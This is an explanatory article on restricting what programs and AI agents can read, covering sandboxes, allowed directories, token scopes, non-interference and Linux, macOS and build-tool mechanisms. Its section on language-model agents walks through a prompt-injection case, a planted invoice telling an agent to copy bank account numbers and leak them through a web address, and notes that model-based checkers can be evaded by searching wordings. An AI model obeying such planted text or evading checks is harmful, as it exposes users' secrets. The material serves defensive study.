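# Limiting what a running program can read: sandboxes, allowed directories and API scopes

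## What a running program can read and who decides

Read access control governs what information a running program can obtain from outside itself. A program that adds up a column of figures needs one file, yet on many personal computers it can open nearly every file its user owns and connect to the internet. Three common ways to narrow this access are sandboxes, which use the operating system to confine a program from outside; allowed directories, which let a program read only certain folders; and access tokens with narrow scopes, which limit what a program can fetch from an online service. All three are older than AI agents, but agents place greater demands on them because a language model picks each next action.

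### Processes, files and accounts

A program on disk is an inert file. In his university lecture notes *The Process Abstraction*, Casanova defines a process as a program in execution, meaning that the operating system has loaded it into memory and the processor is carrying out its instructions. A user who starts the same program twice gets two processes.

A process works freely on the data in its own memory. For nearly everything else, it must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, through system calls, which Arch Linux's *syscalls(2)* manual page describes as the "fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". To read a file, a process typically calls "open" with the file's path, such as /home/ana/invoices/march.pdf. If the request passes the kernel's check, the process receives a handle to the file and uses further calls to read the contents. O'Reilly's *System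 Calls*, a textbook chapter on Linux, lists security among the benefits of this arrangement, because the kernel can examine a request before satisfying it.

The path itself proves nothing about who may read the file, since any process can supply any path. What counts is the user account. Each account has a number, and according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page every process carries user and group numbers that the kernel consults when it checks file permissions. A process that starts another process passes on copies of its own numbers. So when a user called Ana opens a program, it runs with her numbers, and so do any helper programs it launches. (The main exception is a set-user-ID program, which runs with the rights of the account that owns the program file.)

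Security researchers use the term ambient authority for rights that a process has merely because of who started it. The process can open a file those rights cover just by naming it, even though nobody granted it that access for the task at hand. On an ordinary Linux desktop, a calculator that Ana downloaded this morning can open her letters, her tax return and the private keys she uses to log in to other machines.

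The kernel cannot control access to data on another company's server. A program requests that data through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, and the service needs some proof that the request is legitimate. People used to provide this proof by giving the program their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a widely used internet standard, explains that this gives the program far more access than it needs, and that the owner cannot limit how long the access lasts or which data it covers, or revoke it for one program without revoking it for all of them.

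OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope and lifetime. The scope sets which operations or data the holder may use. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, which issues a token to the printing service, so the printing service never sees her password. Access to files can also lead to access to an API. If a program saves its token in a file in Ana's home folder, every other process running under her account can usually read that file and may be able to use the token.

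### Least privilege, complete mediation and the reference monitor

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) collects eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which recur below. Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with only the rights the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when a right has been misused. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to the military's need-to-know rule. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They advise scepticism towards any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the rights may have changed since.

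The component that does the checking is called a reference monitor, a name that comes from a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's recommendation to build such systems around a reference monitor, which compares each attempted access with a list of the authorised ones. One can picture the list as a grid, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and in each cell the permitted operations, such as "read" or "write".

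Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He then applied them to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the machine did not always invoke its monitor. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

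Complete mediation does not guarantee least privilege. When Ana's new calculator tries to open her tax return, the kernel checks the request and allows it because Ana may read that file. The check works correctly, but the list of permissions it uses is too broad for a calculator. Anderson's principal requirement was to limit a program to the references authorised for the user running it, which is roughly what an ordinary user account does. His definition of the monitor also allows a list based on the program's function. Sandboxes, allowed directories and scoped tokens all supply a list narrower than the user's own.

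### Language-model agents

A language model takes in and produces text but cannot open a file by itself. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, by which a model becomes an agent when it "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is a program with defined inputs, such as one that reads a file, searches the web or runs a command.

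The harness is the software around the model that runs this loop (Pirch and colleagues call it the agent runtime). It first assembles a list of messages: standing instructions, tool descriptions, any stored notes about the user, and the user's request. The model receives the list and produces an output. If that output contains a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read the file march.pdf", the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the list, and sends the longer list back to the model for its next output. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or after a fixed maximum number of steps.

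The harness and its tools are ordinary processes, so unless something restricts them, they can open any file that Ana can. Each tool result goes back into the model's input, so what the agent reads can influence what it reads next.

Many tools come from outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them, lets one harness use tools from many suppliers. Each tool comes with a description that tells the model how to use it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that these descriptions are instructions from an external party, and compares them to the code that a web page loads from other sites while it runs. Browsers have separate compartments for such code and can usually tell which address it came from. The paper argues that agents have no dependable equivalent of either.

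This allows prompt injection, in which material that an agent reads contains text that the model follows as if it were the user's instruction. A supplier's invoice might contain, in small print, a sentence telling the reader to open the folder of bank statements and copy out the account numbers. A person would find this odd, but a model receives the invoice and Ana's request as one stretch of text and may comply. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context.

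A harness cannot have the model ignore every instruction it comes across, because some of them are useful. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise a problem report, finds that the report depends on another one, and summarises both. The user would probably be pleased. This differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have poor information about where an instruction came from.

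### Why an agent is harder to restrict than an ordinary program

An ordinary application does a fixed set of jobs. On Android phones, as Christodorescu and colleagues describe, the developer chooses from a list of permissions, the user sees the choice at installation, and an outsider can analyse the code to check whether the application needs what it requests. An agent, by contrast, combines a general-purpose harness with a sentence from the user, and what it reads is determined only during the run. No developer wrote a policy for the task, because the task wasn't known in advance.

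Their example is an agent in a web browser that is told to add a comment to issue 745 saying that the work is done. The issue is in GitLab, a site where programmers store code and track problems. The least-privilege policy lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs the comment box. One could clear its memory and work out a new policy from scratch, which is safe but throws away what it has learned. If the memory is kept, untrusted text from the web page is already in view when the new policy is worked out, and might influence it.

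Christodorescu and colleagues are doubtful about having a model do the checking as well, although a model can at least interpret the task. If a checker correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests (an illustrative figure), an attacker can search for wordings that fall in the remaining 1%. No one can prove that a model will always enforce a rule, and Christodorescu and colleagues think provable defences that rely on a model may be impossible. That is a strong claim, but here it is enough that a model cannot meet Anderson's requirement for a mechanism that people can test completely.

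A conventional check can be vulnerable if it isn't isolated from the code that processes input. In the same four agents, Pirch and colleagues found that the code controlling file access ran with the same privileges as the input-processing code. An attacker who gains control of the input-processing code may be able to alter the check too.

### Three grades of read access

Programs differ in world coupling, the term used here for how much their behaviour depends on what they read from outside themselves while running. Limiting what a program can read caps its world coupling, and three grades of limit are enough for most purposes: pinhole, scoped and broad. These labels are coined here and are not standard terms in the security literature.

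Suppose Ana asks an agent to total the invoices in her folder /home/ana/invoices. With pinhole access, the agent receives a single named item or answer, or in this case only the files someone hands it. With scoped access, it may read a bounded set, in this case the folder. With broad access, it may read the web and everything Ana can read.

| Grade | What the agent can read | Who picks the files | What can go wrong with the total |
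|---|---|---|---|
| Pinhole | The invoices Ana attaches to her request | Ana, before the run | Ana forgets one, and the agent cannot find it |
| Scoped | Everything in the invoices folder | The model, within the folder Ana named | One invoice is in dollars, and the folder holds no exchange rate |
| Broad | Every file Ana's account can open, and the web | The model, with no boundary short of Ana's own | The agent finds an old draft elsewhere on the disk and counts it as well |

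More access makes some tasks possible, and a limit that is too tight causes its own wrong answers. The grade describes only what the agent is allowed to read. An agent with broad access might open only the invoices, and its world coupling on that run would be low.

There are three reasons to prefer the narrower grades where the task allows it. The most obvious is that secrets can leak. Pirch and colleagues note that agents in the style of OpenClaw need keys for the model service, passwords or tokens for the user's accounts, and local files. Valuable material therefore tends to be within their reach. Christodorescu and colleagues collected 11 real attacks, including one that extracted data through Microsoft Copilot and one that leaked secrets from the coding agent Devin. They class both as failures of least privilege. An agent with pinhole access to Ana's invoices can still leak the invoices,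 but it can't leak a private key because it can't read one.

Hostile text is another reason to limit access. Each additional source an agent can read gives attackers another place to leave instructions, and anyone can add to the web. Narrow access limits what injected instructions can accomplish, though some danger remains because the malicious invoice may be one of the files Ana attached herself. Under pinhole access the instructions can corrupt the total, but under broad access they can make the agent read the bank statements and leak the account numbers by requesting a web address that contains them.

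The remaining reason to limit what an agent can read is to make its results easier to reproduce. If an agent looks up an exchange rate on the web, Ana may get a different total tomorrow from the same invoices, and she will struggle to find out why unless someone recorded what the agent read. Pirch and colleagues observe that even a skill, a written description of how to do a job that users can add to an agent, can produce different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. They raise this as a security problem, but it also makes results hard to reproduce. Pinhole access fixes the inputs in advance, so a colleague can rerun the task on the same files. The answer may still differ, since most models choose their words partly at random, but a changed web page or a stray file can't be the cause.

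## What a limit on reading guarantees

If Ana's agent cannot reach the web, a changed web page cannot alter the total of her invoices. The same reasoning applies to any program and any outside information it cannot reach. That information may be a secret, such as the balance on Ana's bank statement, or material that should not influence the program, such as a sentence an attacker planted on a web page.

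### The argument step by step

1. A program's output is a function of its inputs and of what it reads while it runs.
2. Neither the inputs nor anything the program can read carries information about X.
3. So the output neither depends on X nor reveals X.

"Function" has its mathematical sense here, so the same inputs and readings always produce the same output. The argument also covers a program that uses random numbers, if those numbers count as an input and are independent of X. The probability of each output then stays fixed, though the output itself may vary.

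In symbols, let i stand for the inputs, r for the full sequence of things the program reads, and f for the program, so that the output is f(i, r). Compare two situations that differ only in X, which has the value x in one and x′ in the other:

If i(x) = i(x′) and r(x) = r(x′), then f(i(x), r(x)) = f(i(x′), r(x′)).

If no single reply varies with X, r will be the same in both situations, even though the program chooses what to read as it goes along. Its first request depends only on the inputs, which are the same. If the reply is also the same, the program reaches the same state and makes the same second request, and so on until it stops. Refusals count as replies too. For example, if the system returns "permission denied" for a file that exists and "no such file" for one that doesn't, a program with no right to open the file can still find out whether it exists.

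An output can reveal X without depending on it. Ana's invoices show roughly what her customers paid her, which gives a fair idea of her bank balance. An agent that reads only the invoices would produce the same total if someone edited her bank statement, so the total doesn't depend on the statement, but anyone who sees the total can still estimate the balance. The output doesn't depend on X if changing X changes nothing the program reads. To guarantee that the output reveals nothing about X, what the program reads must also be statistically independent of X, and two facts about the same person's finances are rarely independent.

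Security researchers treat confidentiality and integrity as separate aims. *SPA* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, uses "confidentiality" for rules that keep sensitive data from unauthorised recipients and "integrity" for rules that keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need better inputs. A read limit can serve both aims, because it can keep both private keys and hostile web pages out of an agent's reach.

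### Non-interference and confinement

The conclusion of the argument is called non-interference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). SRI, the research institute whose computer science laboratory developed the theory, describes it in terms of domains, which are separate parts of a system. One domain does not interfere with another if nothing it does can affect the outputs that the other sees afterwards. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, a definition was needed because the Bell–LaPadula model, which military systems used to keep classified data from people without clearance, described access-control mechanisms but did not define the absence of an illegal flow of information. With a definition, one can check whether a mechanism is enough to prevent such flows.

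Non-interference also covers leaks that involve no copying. An agent that reads Ana's balance and replies "yes" if it exceeds 10,000 has copied nothing from the statement, but its reply depends on the balance. FIDES, a defence that *SPA* describes, labels a model's context according to the sensitivity and trustworthiness of everything in it, then blocks tool calls that the labels forbid. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proves a non-interference theorem for programs that call language models, points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover leaks through choices like the agent's yes-or-no reply.

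Lampson studied a closely related problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs a service, a program that somebody else wrote and may have rigged. Lampson took it as known how to keep the service away from data the customer hadn't granted it. He wanted to stop the service from sending its owner the data it had legitimately received. A confined program can transmit information only to its caller.

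Lampson studied what a program sends, whereas a read limit concerns what a program receives. But every leak has a receiver, which gets information through a route that file permissions did not block. His list of leaks is therefore also a list of ways the second premise can fail.

### Side channels

One of the channels Lampson describes needs only permission to read. Some systems prevent a program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. The service opens a file to signal 1 and closes it to signal 0. The owner's program tries to open the same file for writing and gets the bit from whether the attempt succeeds. Two more files act as clocks to synchronize the programs for each bit. The contents of the files don't matter. The operating system can block this channel by giving the service a private copy whenever another program tries to write to the file.

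Timing is harder to deal with. In an example from the University of North Carolina, a program computes for a fixed interval to send a 1 and sleeps for the same interval to send a 0, while an accomplice watches how busy the machine is. Other programs add noise, but Lampson observed that a suitable code can get the message through as long as the program has any effect on the machine, though transmission may be very slow. He proposed that the operating system slow the program down or generate spurious disk activity until the program's visible behaviour matched what the customer had specified, and he warned that this might be very inefficient.

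A channel of this kind, which carries information although nobody designed it to, is a covert channel if the sender uses it deliberately and a side channel if the sender leaks information by accident. Encryption hardware is the standard example of a side channel, because the time it takes can vary with the secret key, and an attacker can measure that time. *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks* (Backes and Köpf, 2008) found that message blinding, the common defence against these timing attacks, slows the leak but still lets the attacker obtain the complete secret eventually.

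Read limits are still useful. Ana's calculator can learn her bank balance from the load on the machine only if another process is handling the balance at that moment, and that process either has timing that varies with the balance or is helping the calculator on purpose. That takes far more effort than opening a file. Designers of defences for agents often set this problem aside. *APPA* (2026), a system that controls information flow in agents, excludes covert timing channels from its formal guarantee. The theorem in *The LLMbda Calculus* is "termination-insensitive", meaning it does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes.

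### What the program knew already

A limit on reading takes effect when the program starts, and the program may have learned X before then. In Lampson's first example of a leak, a service remembers a customer's data and gives it to the service's owner the next time the owner calls it. He concluded that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anything the program remembers is part of its inputs, which must also be free of X under the argument's second premise.

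Saved web pages and an agent's stored notes about its user are memory in this sense, and one can delete them. A language model's training data can't be deleted in the same way, because the model is a large set of numbers computed from that data, and those numbers are an input to every run. Suppose one of Ana's invoices is in dollars and she has given the agent no exchange rate. A model without web access may convert the amount at an outdated rate from its training text, and clearing the conversation won't remove that rate. The premise is much safer for facts that were never in the training text, such as the contents of Ana's private files or yesterday's news.

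### How much a narrow channel can carry

Some systems have to reveal information about the secrets they handle. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives the example of an election, which must publish a tally that depends on secret votes. A password check is another, since rejecting a wrong guess reveals that the password is something else. Non-interference fails in both cases, so it is useful to know how much secret information the system reveals.

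For example, a payroll service might answer only yes or no. Each salary has one of 1,024 levels, numbered 0 to 1,023, and an agent may ask whether Ana's level is at least a given number. Her level is 700. Each question in the table halves the number of levels still possible.

| Question | Is her level at least … | Answer | Levels still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | yes | 512 to 1,023 (512 levels) |
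| 2 | 768 | no | 512 to 767 (256) |
| 3 | 640 | yes | 640 to 767 (128) |
| 4 | 704 | no | 640 to 703 (64) |
| 5 | 672 | yes | 672 to 703 (32) |
| 6 | 688 | yes | 688 to 703 (16) |
| 7 | 696 | yes | 696 to 703 (8) |
| 8 | 700 | yes | 700 to 703 (4) |
| 9 | 702 | no | 700 to 701 (2) |
| 10 | 701 | no | 700 (1) |

Ten questions are enough for any level, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Nine are not, however clever the questions, and this follows from counting the possible answers. An answer of k bits takes one of at most 2ᵏ values, so n answers can form at most 2ᵏ × 2ᵏ × … × 2ᵏ = 2ⁿᵏ different sequences. Once the asker has settled on a strategy, each possible value of the secret leads to exactly one sequence, and the asker cannot tell apart two values that lead to the same one. The answers therefore sort the N possible values into at most 2ⁿᵏ groups. The asker can be certain of finding the value only if there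 are at least as many groups as values:

2ⁿᵏ ≥ N, or equivalently nk ≥ log₂ N.

One answer carries at most k bits, so n answers carry at most nk bits. The salary takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits and k = 1, so n must be at least 10.

The bound still holds if the questioner chooses each question based on earlier answers, because those answers already determine which question comes next. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) proves the general result that a deterministic system can leak at most the logarithm of the largest number of outputs that a questioner could see while following one strategy. Asking questions at random doesn't raise this limit. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) gives a short proof of the corresponding result for a program that produces a single output.

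Mestel measures a leak by how much it improves the chance of guessing the secret. nk bits multiply that chance by at most 2ⁿᵏ. If all salary levels are equally likely, a blind guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, and after three answers the chance is at most 1 in 128. The same upper bound applies to secrets that never appear in the service's answers but are correlated with them, such as Ana's tax bill.

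Many questions extract far less than the maximum. A yes-or-no answer leaks a full bit if both replies are equally likely. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) considers a check of a random 64-bit password, where the answer is almost certainly no. One such check leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average.

Averages can mislead, though, as Smith shows with two small programs. Suppose the secret is a number with 65,536 equally likely values. One program reveals the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The other always reveals the last three binary digits. The second looks worse by the usual average, because it leaks 3 bits and the first leaks about 2.2. But someone who sees the first program's output can guess the secret correctly at least one time in eight, compared with one time in 8,192 for the second. Counting possible outputs reflects this risk better.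 The first program has 8,193 of them, or about 13 bits, and the second has eight, or 3 bits.

The count has to include every reply the asker can distinguish. If the payroll service sometimes refuses to answer, it has three possible replies instead of two, and the bound no longer rules out finding the salary in seven questions, since 3⁷ = 2,187. Measurable differences in response time add more distinguishable replies. A free-text reply can carry much more information, because 500 characters at 8 bits each can hold 4,000 bits, enough for 400 such salaries.

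Pinhole access therefore needs a limit on the number of queries as well as on the size of each answer. The query limit should apply to the secret across all runs of the program. If each run allows three queries, someone who combines the answers from four runs can find the salary. Backes and Köpf note that the number of measurements may depend on how often a system reuses a key, so replacing the key early has the same effect as a query limit. This works for a password, which Ana can change, but not for her salary. Lampson accepted a similar compromise for covert channels, where a customer who can tolerate some leakage may cap a channel's capacity instead of closing it.

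### Software builds

Programmers use read limits to keep software builds correct, a purpose that has little to do with secrets. Building a large program takes thousands of small steps, such as compiling one source file, and most don't change from one day to the next. Bazel, a widely used build tool, saves the result of each step and reuses it while the step's declared inputs stay the same. This is safe only if the result depends on nothing else. If a step also reads an undeclared file and that file changes, Bazel reuses an outdated result. According to Bazel's documentation, one bad entry in a shared store of results affects every developer on the project.

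For each step, Bazel creates a directory that contains the declared inputs and runs the tool there. VirtusLab's *2.3.2 Sandboxing* demonstrates this with a step that prints the file config/input.txt without declaring it. The step works with sandboxing off, but when sandboxing is on, Bazel 9.0.0 stops with "No such file or directory", although the file is in the project. Once the programmer declares the file, Bazel places it in the directory and the step can read it.

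A tool that uses a full path such as /usr/include/stdio.h can still read files elsewhere on the machine. On Linux, the standard sandbox stops a build step from changing those files but does not hide them. Bazel's *Design Document* (2016) explains that some users mainly wanted protection from accidents, such as a faulty test that wipes the disk, and found the existing list of allowed directories too strict. Others wanted fully reproducible builds and found the list too loose because it let steps read operating-system files. As a compromise, the design made the whole file system readable by default, except for the project's own source directory at its usual location.

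Network access is also on by default, according to VirtusLab's *3.2.6 Hermeticity Settings*, so a step can fetch undeclared data. Bazel has options to block the network and to hide every file that the programmer has neither declared nor explicitly allowed. Bazel's *Implement Hermetic sandbox with support for hardlinks* describes the file-hiding mode, which is experimental. Without such settings, the sandbox catches many mistakes but does not satisfy the second premise. VirtusLab's *5.8.2 Diagnosing Sandbox Issues* cautions that a passing build does not prove that the programmer declared every input. Even in a perfect sandbox, a step could insert the current time or a random number into its result.

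Following Lampson's rule about memory can also slow down compilation. Some compilers run faster if they keep a cache between steps, and a fresh sandbox for each step makes the cache useless. Bazel can leave the compiler running so that it keeps its cache, but according to the documentation, this weakens the sandbox's guarantees.

Nix, a tool that builds and installs software from written recipes, is stricter. Its sandbox is on by default and, according to MyNixOS's *nix.settings.sandbox*, blocks dependencies outside the Nix store, the directory where Nix keeps its inputs and results. The machine's owner can make further paths visible, and Zakaria (2026) shows in *The Nix sandbox is a hidden input* that this can change what a recipe produces. He wrote a recipe that prints the contents of a file called /truth as the answer to 2 + 2, or prints 4 if the file is missing. The normal sandbox has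 no such file, so the result was 4. When he made a file containing 5 visible at that path and ran the same recipe, the result was "2 + 2 = 5". Nix stored it under the same name as before, because it computes the name from the recipe, which doesn't list the extra path.

Zakaria had run into the problem while building OpenJDK, a version of the Java programming tools, from recipes written for a related system called Guix. The Guix sandbox contains no /bin/sh, the standard command interpreter, but his Nix sandbox did. A script that should have failed therefore ran and broke the result, which he had already uploaded to his store of finished builds. Adding the visible paths to the name would expose such differences. But it would also stop people with slightly different versions of the interpreter from sharing results, so he is unsure whether to call the behaviour a bug.

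#### Downloads with a known result

Nix gives certain steps network access so that they can download source code. The recipe for such a step must state in advance the hash of the result, a short string computed from the file's contents. With a modern hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. After the download, Nix hashes the file and fails the step if the hash doesn't match. The Nix manual page *Content-addressing derivation outputs* calls this "carefully controlled impurity". The step may read anything on the web, but only one result can pass to later steps, so nothing it reads can change that result.

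The bit-counting argument leads to the same conclusion. A successful download has only one possible output, so it conveys log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The step can also fail, so there are two possible outcomes, which convey at most one bit. In a forum discussion, *Allow internet access during checkPhase?*, one participant suggests using that bit on purpose. A step with a fixed result could run tests over the network and either fail or produce a known message that the tests had passed.

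A match with the fixed hash proves that the downloaded file is the expected one, but not that it is harmless. The hash also doesn't stop a download step with network access from sending out whatever it can read.

The protection also assumes that nothing can alter the result after the check. NVD's *CVE-2024-27297 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how that assumption failed on Linux. A download step could pass another program a handle to its output file, and that program could change the file after Nix had registered it as valid. The repair introduced a worse flaw, which let users who could submit builds overwrite files with the system administrator's rights. *Nix security advisory* announced the second flaw in 2026, along with fixes in version 2.34.5 and in updates to several older versions.

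### Misuse of what lies inside the limit

A limit on reading only keeps a program from reading data outside the limit. Ana's agent can still mishandle the invoices it needs, and a compiler that reads only its declared source files can still insert a back door into the program it produces.

Lampson listed two ways a service can harm a customer who has blocked all unauthorised access: it may not do what its owner advertised, or it may leak the data the customer gave it. He saw no general technical solution to the first problem short of certifying the program, though the customer at least has the wrong output as evidence. A leak generally leaves no sign, so Ana could receive a correct total from an agent that had just sent her invoices to someone else.

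## Sandboxes enforced by the operating system

A sandbox is an execution environment in which a mechanism outside the program restricts the files, network and other resources the program can reach. The kernel usually supplies that mechanism because it already handles the program's system calls. A working sandbox can keep a program from reading a user's bank statement even if the program is faulty, has been tampered with or is following an attacker's instructions.

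### What counts as a sandbox

A sandbox, as defined here, is enforced from outside the program. A path check inside a tool doesn't qualify, because an attacker who takes over the tool can skip it.

Many harnesses check the text of a command before they run it. This is also weaker than a sandbox, because the text "python3 total.py" doesn't show which files the script will open. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, likewise distinguishes the harness's check of the command text from the operating system's restrictions, which apply to the running process even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

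An instruction to the model, such as "read only the invoices folder", is weaker still. It makes the model less likely to request other files but does not block a request if the model makes one.

A program can also sandbox itself by asking the kernel to remove some of its access. The kernel then prevents the program from regaining that access, so the restriction is outside the program's control and fits the definition.

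### One request under different mechanisms

Suppose Ana starts a program, and it calls "open" on /home/ana/bank/statement.pdf. Without a sandbox, the kernel finds the file, checks that the process has Ana's user ID, and returns a handle. Sandboxing mechanisms interrupt this sequence at different points.

Linux arranges all files in a single tree that starts at "/". A mount namespace gives a group of processes a private version of that tree. The tool bubblewrap (bwrap) creates a mount namespace and starts a program inside it. According to the *bwrap* manual page on ManKier, the private tree is empty at first, and the person running the command adds whatever the program should have access to. If Ana's bank statement is at /home/ana/bank and nobody adds that path, a program that tries to open it gets the error "No such file or directory". It would get the same error if Ana had no bank statement,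 so the error doesn't reveal that the file exists.

Landlock, a part of the Linux kernel, checks a program's access to files without changing the folder tree. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains how any process can use it without administrator rights. The process lists the kinds of action to restrict, such as reading files and listing folders. It then adds rules that permit those actions beneath particular folders, and asks the kernel to enforce the restrictions. When the program tries to open a file for reading, the kernel looks for a rule that permits this on the file or on a folder above it. If there is none, the attempt fails with "Permission denied".

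That reply reveals more to the program than bubblewrap's does. Landlock cannot yet restrict "stat", the system call that returns a file's size and dates, so the program can find out that the statement exists, how long it is and when it last changed. Landlock also denies only the kinds of action that the process listed, so if the list covers writing but not reading, every file stays as readable as before. The kernel checks a file when the program opens it, so files already open when the restriction began remain readable.

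On macOS, the corresponding mechanism is Seatbelt. The kernel consults a profile, which is a list of rules attached to the process. A profile might deny all file access except reading inside the invoices folder, so the request for the statement fails. Seatbelt checks the path after the system has followed any links. In Anthropic's example, /tmp on macOS is a link to /private/tmp, so a rule has to name /private/tmp to take effect.

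With FreeBSD's Capsicum mechanism, a process that enters capability mode can no longer open files by their full paths. It can use only the handles it already holds and those it obtains through them. With a handle to the invoices folder, it can open march.pdf inside that folder. The request for the bank statement fails because it starts from "/", for which the process has no handle. Running under Ana's user number is no longer enough to open a file, so the process has no ambient authority over files.

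WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, achieves something similar without relying on the kernel. A WebAssembly program cannot make system calls and can call only the functions provided by its runtime, the program that executes it. WASI is a standard set of these functions, and its file functions give access only to folders that the runtime opened in advance. If the runtime opened only the invoices folder, the program cannot read the statement. But the runtime is usually an ordinary process with all of Ana's rights, so a bug in it could expose everything she can read.

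Linux now has a mode close to Capsicum's. According to Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More*, version 7.3 introduced failfs, a file system in which every operation fails. The Linux kernel documentation's *failfs* page explains that a process can make failfs the starting point for its full paths. After that, lookups succeed only from folder handles it already holds. The process can no longer start most ordinary programs, because those programs use a full path to find the code that loads their libraries. Leaving this mode is currently difficult, but the kernel developers don't promise it will stay that way.

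### Why seccomp cannot judge a path

Another Linux mechanism, seccomp, lets a process install a filter on its own system calls. The filter receives each call's number and arguments, and can allow the call, make it fail or end the process.

The filter cannot recognize the bank statement by its path, because the argument that "open" receives is only the memory address where the text of the path begins. The filter gets that address as a number and cannot look up what is stored there. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, this restriction is deliberate, because a program might otherwise change the path after the filter had read and approved it but before the kernel used it.

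A seccomp filter can therefore block every use of "open" or allow every use, but it cannot allow invoices and refuse bank statements. It is more useful when the arguments alone contain enough information to decide whether to allow a call. For example, the type of network connection is a plain number, so a filter can stop a program from creating connections of a given type. Claude Code uses such a filter to block Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to talk to each other. The Linux kernel documentation states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and recommends it as a component for people who build sandboxes.

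A filter can also pause a call and refer it to a supervising process. The supervisor must copy the path into its own memory before deciding, for the same reason. It can then open the file itself and pass the handle to the program, so the program cannot substitute another path. Salaün warns that ordinary processes enforcing limits on kernel resources can have race conditions like this one or misjudge what the kernel will do. Landlock avoids the problem by checking inside the kernel.

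### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Containers package a program with its own libraries and run it in its own namespaces. They are still ordinary processes on the host, the machine that runs them, and they use the host's kernel. An error in that kernel could let a program in a container read the host's files.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel in between. This substitute kernel runs as an ordinary process, handles the program's system calls itself, and makes a smaller set of calls to the real kernel. A virtual machine goes further and runs a complete operating system on simulated hardware.

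| Environment | What it has of its own | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process under Landlock or Seatbelt | A set of rules | The kernel and the file tree |
| Bubblewrap | A private file tree, and optionally a private network and process list | The kernel and whichever folders someone attaches |
| Container | The same, and usually its own libraries | The kernel and any attached folders |
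| gVisor | The same as a container, with a substitute kernel | The host kernel, through fewer system calls, and any attached folders |
| Virtual machine | A full kernel and simulated hardware | The physical machine, the software that simulates the hardware, and any attached folders |

Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the options for Claude Code. This describes how hard the boundary is to break, not how much the program can read inside it. If Ana attaches her whole home folder to a virtual machine, the program can read her bank statement without breaking the boundary. Bubblewrap with only the invoices folder attached has a weaker boundary but gives the program far less to read.

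Salaün criticizes namespaces as a means of control, arguing that they were not designed for it, don't allow fine-grained rules, and are complex enough to cause security problems of their own. As Landlock's lead developer, he has a stake in the comparison, but others share the concern about complexity. Ubuntu has restricted the creation of user namespaces by default since version 24.04, so bubblewrap needs an explicit exception there.

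Landlock has flaws too. In July, *Landlock fix for v7.2-rc4* (Salaün, 2026) closed a gap in Landlock's rule for network connections. Still, Landlock comes closer than most mechanisms to meeting Anderson's requirement that people be able to test a reference monitor completely. *Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (Salaün, 2026) reports that tests cover 91.6% of Landlock's 2,571 lines. But those lines depend on the rest of the kernel, which is thousands of times larger. Every guarantee in this section therefore holds only as long as nobody finds an exploitable error in the code that enforces it.

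### Attaching what is needed or hiding what is secret

A read policy can start with nothing and add the folders the task needs, or start with the whole disk and hide the sensitive parts. Both approaches could in principle expose the same files, but the first is much more reliable.

Ana has to know where every secret is to hide them all. She might remember the bank folder and her private keys but forget the browser's saved passwords, a backup on an external drive or the file where her command line stores everything she has typed. If she instead attaches what the task needs, she only has to know about the invoices folder.

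If she forgets to attach a folder, the program stops with an error, as the Bazel build step did when its programmer had not declared a file. But if she forgets to hide one, the program works normally and she gets no warning that it can read too much.

A list of excluded files can also miss files created after the list is made. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a tool separate from Claude Code, blocks writes to certain sensitive files. On Linux, according to Anthropic, it lists those files once at launch, so it misses any that the session creates later. On macOS, it checks each write, so it covers new files too. Anthropic describes this problem for writes, but a list of unreadable files made at launch would have the same gap.

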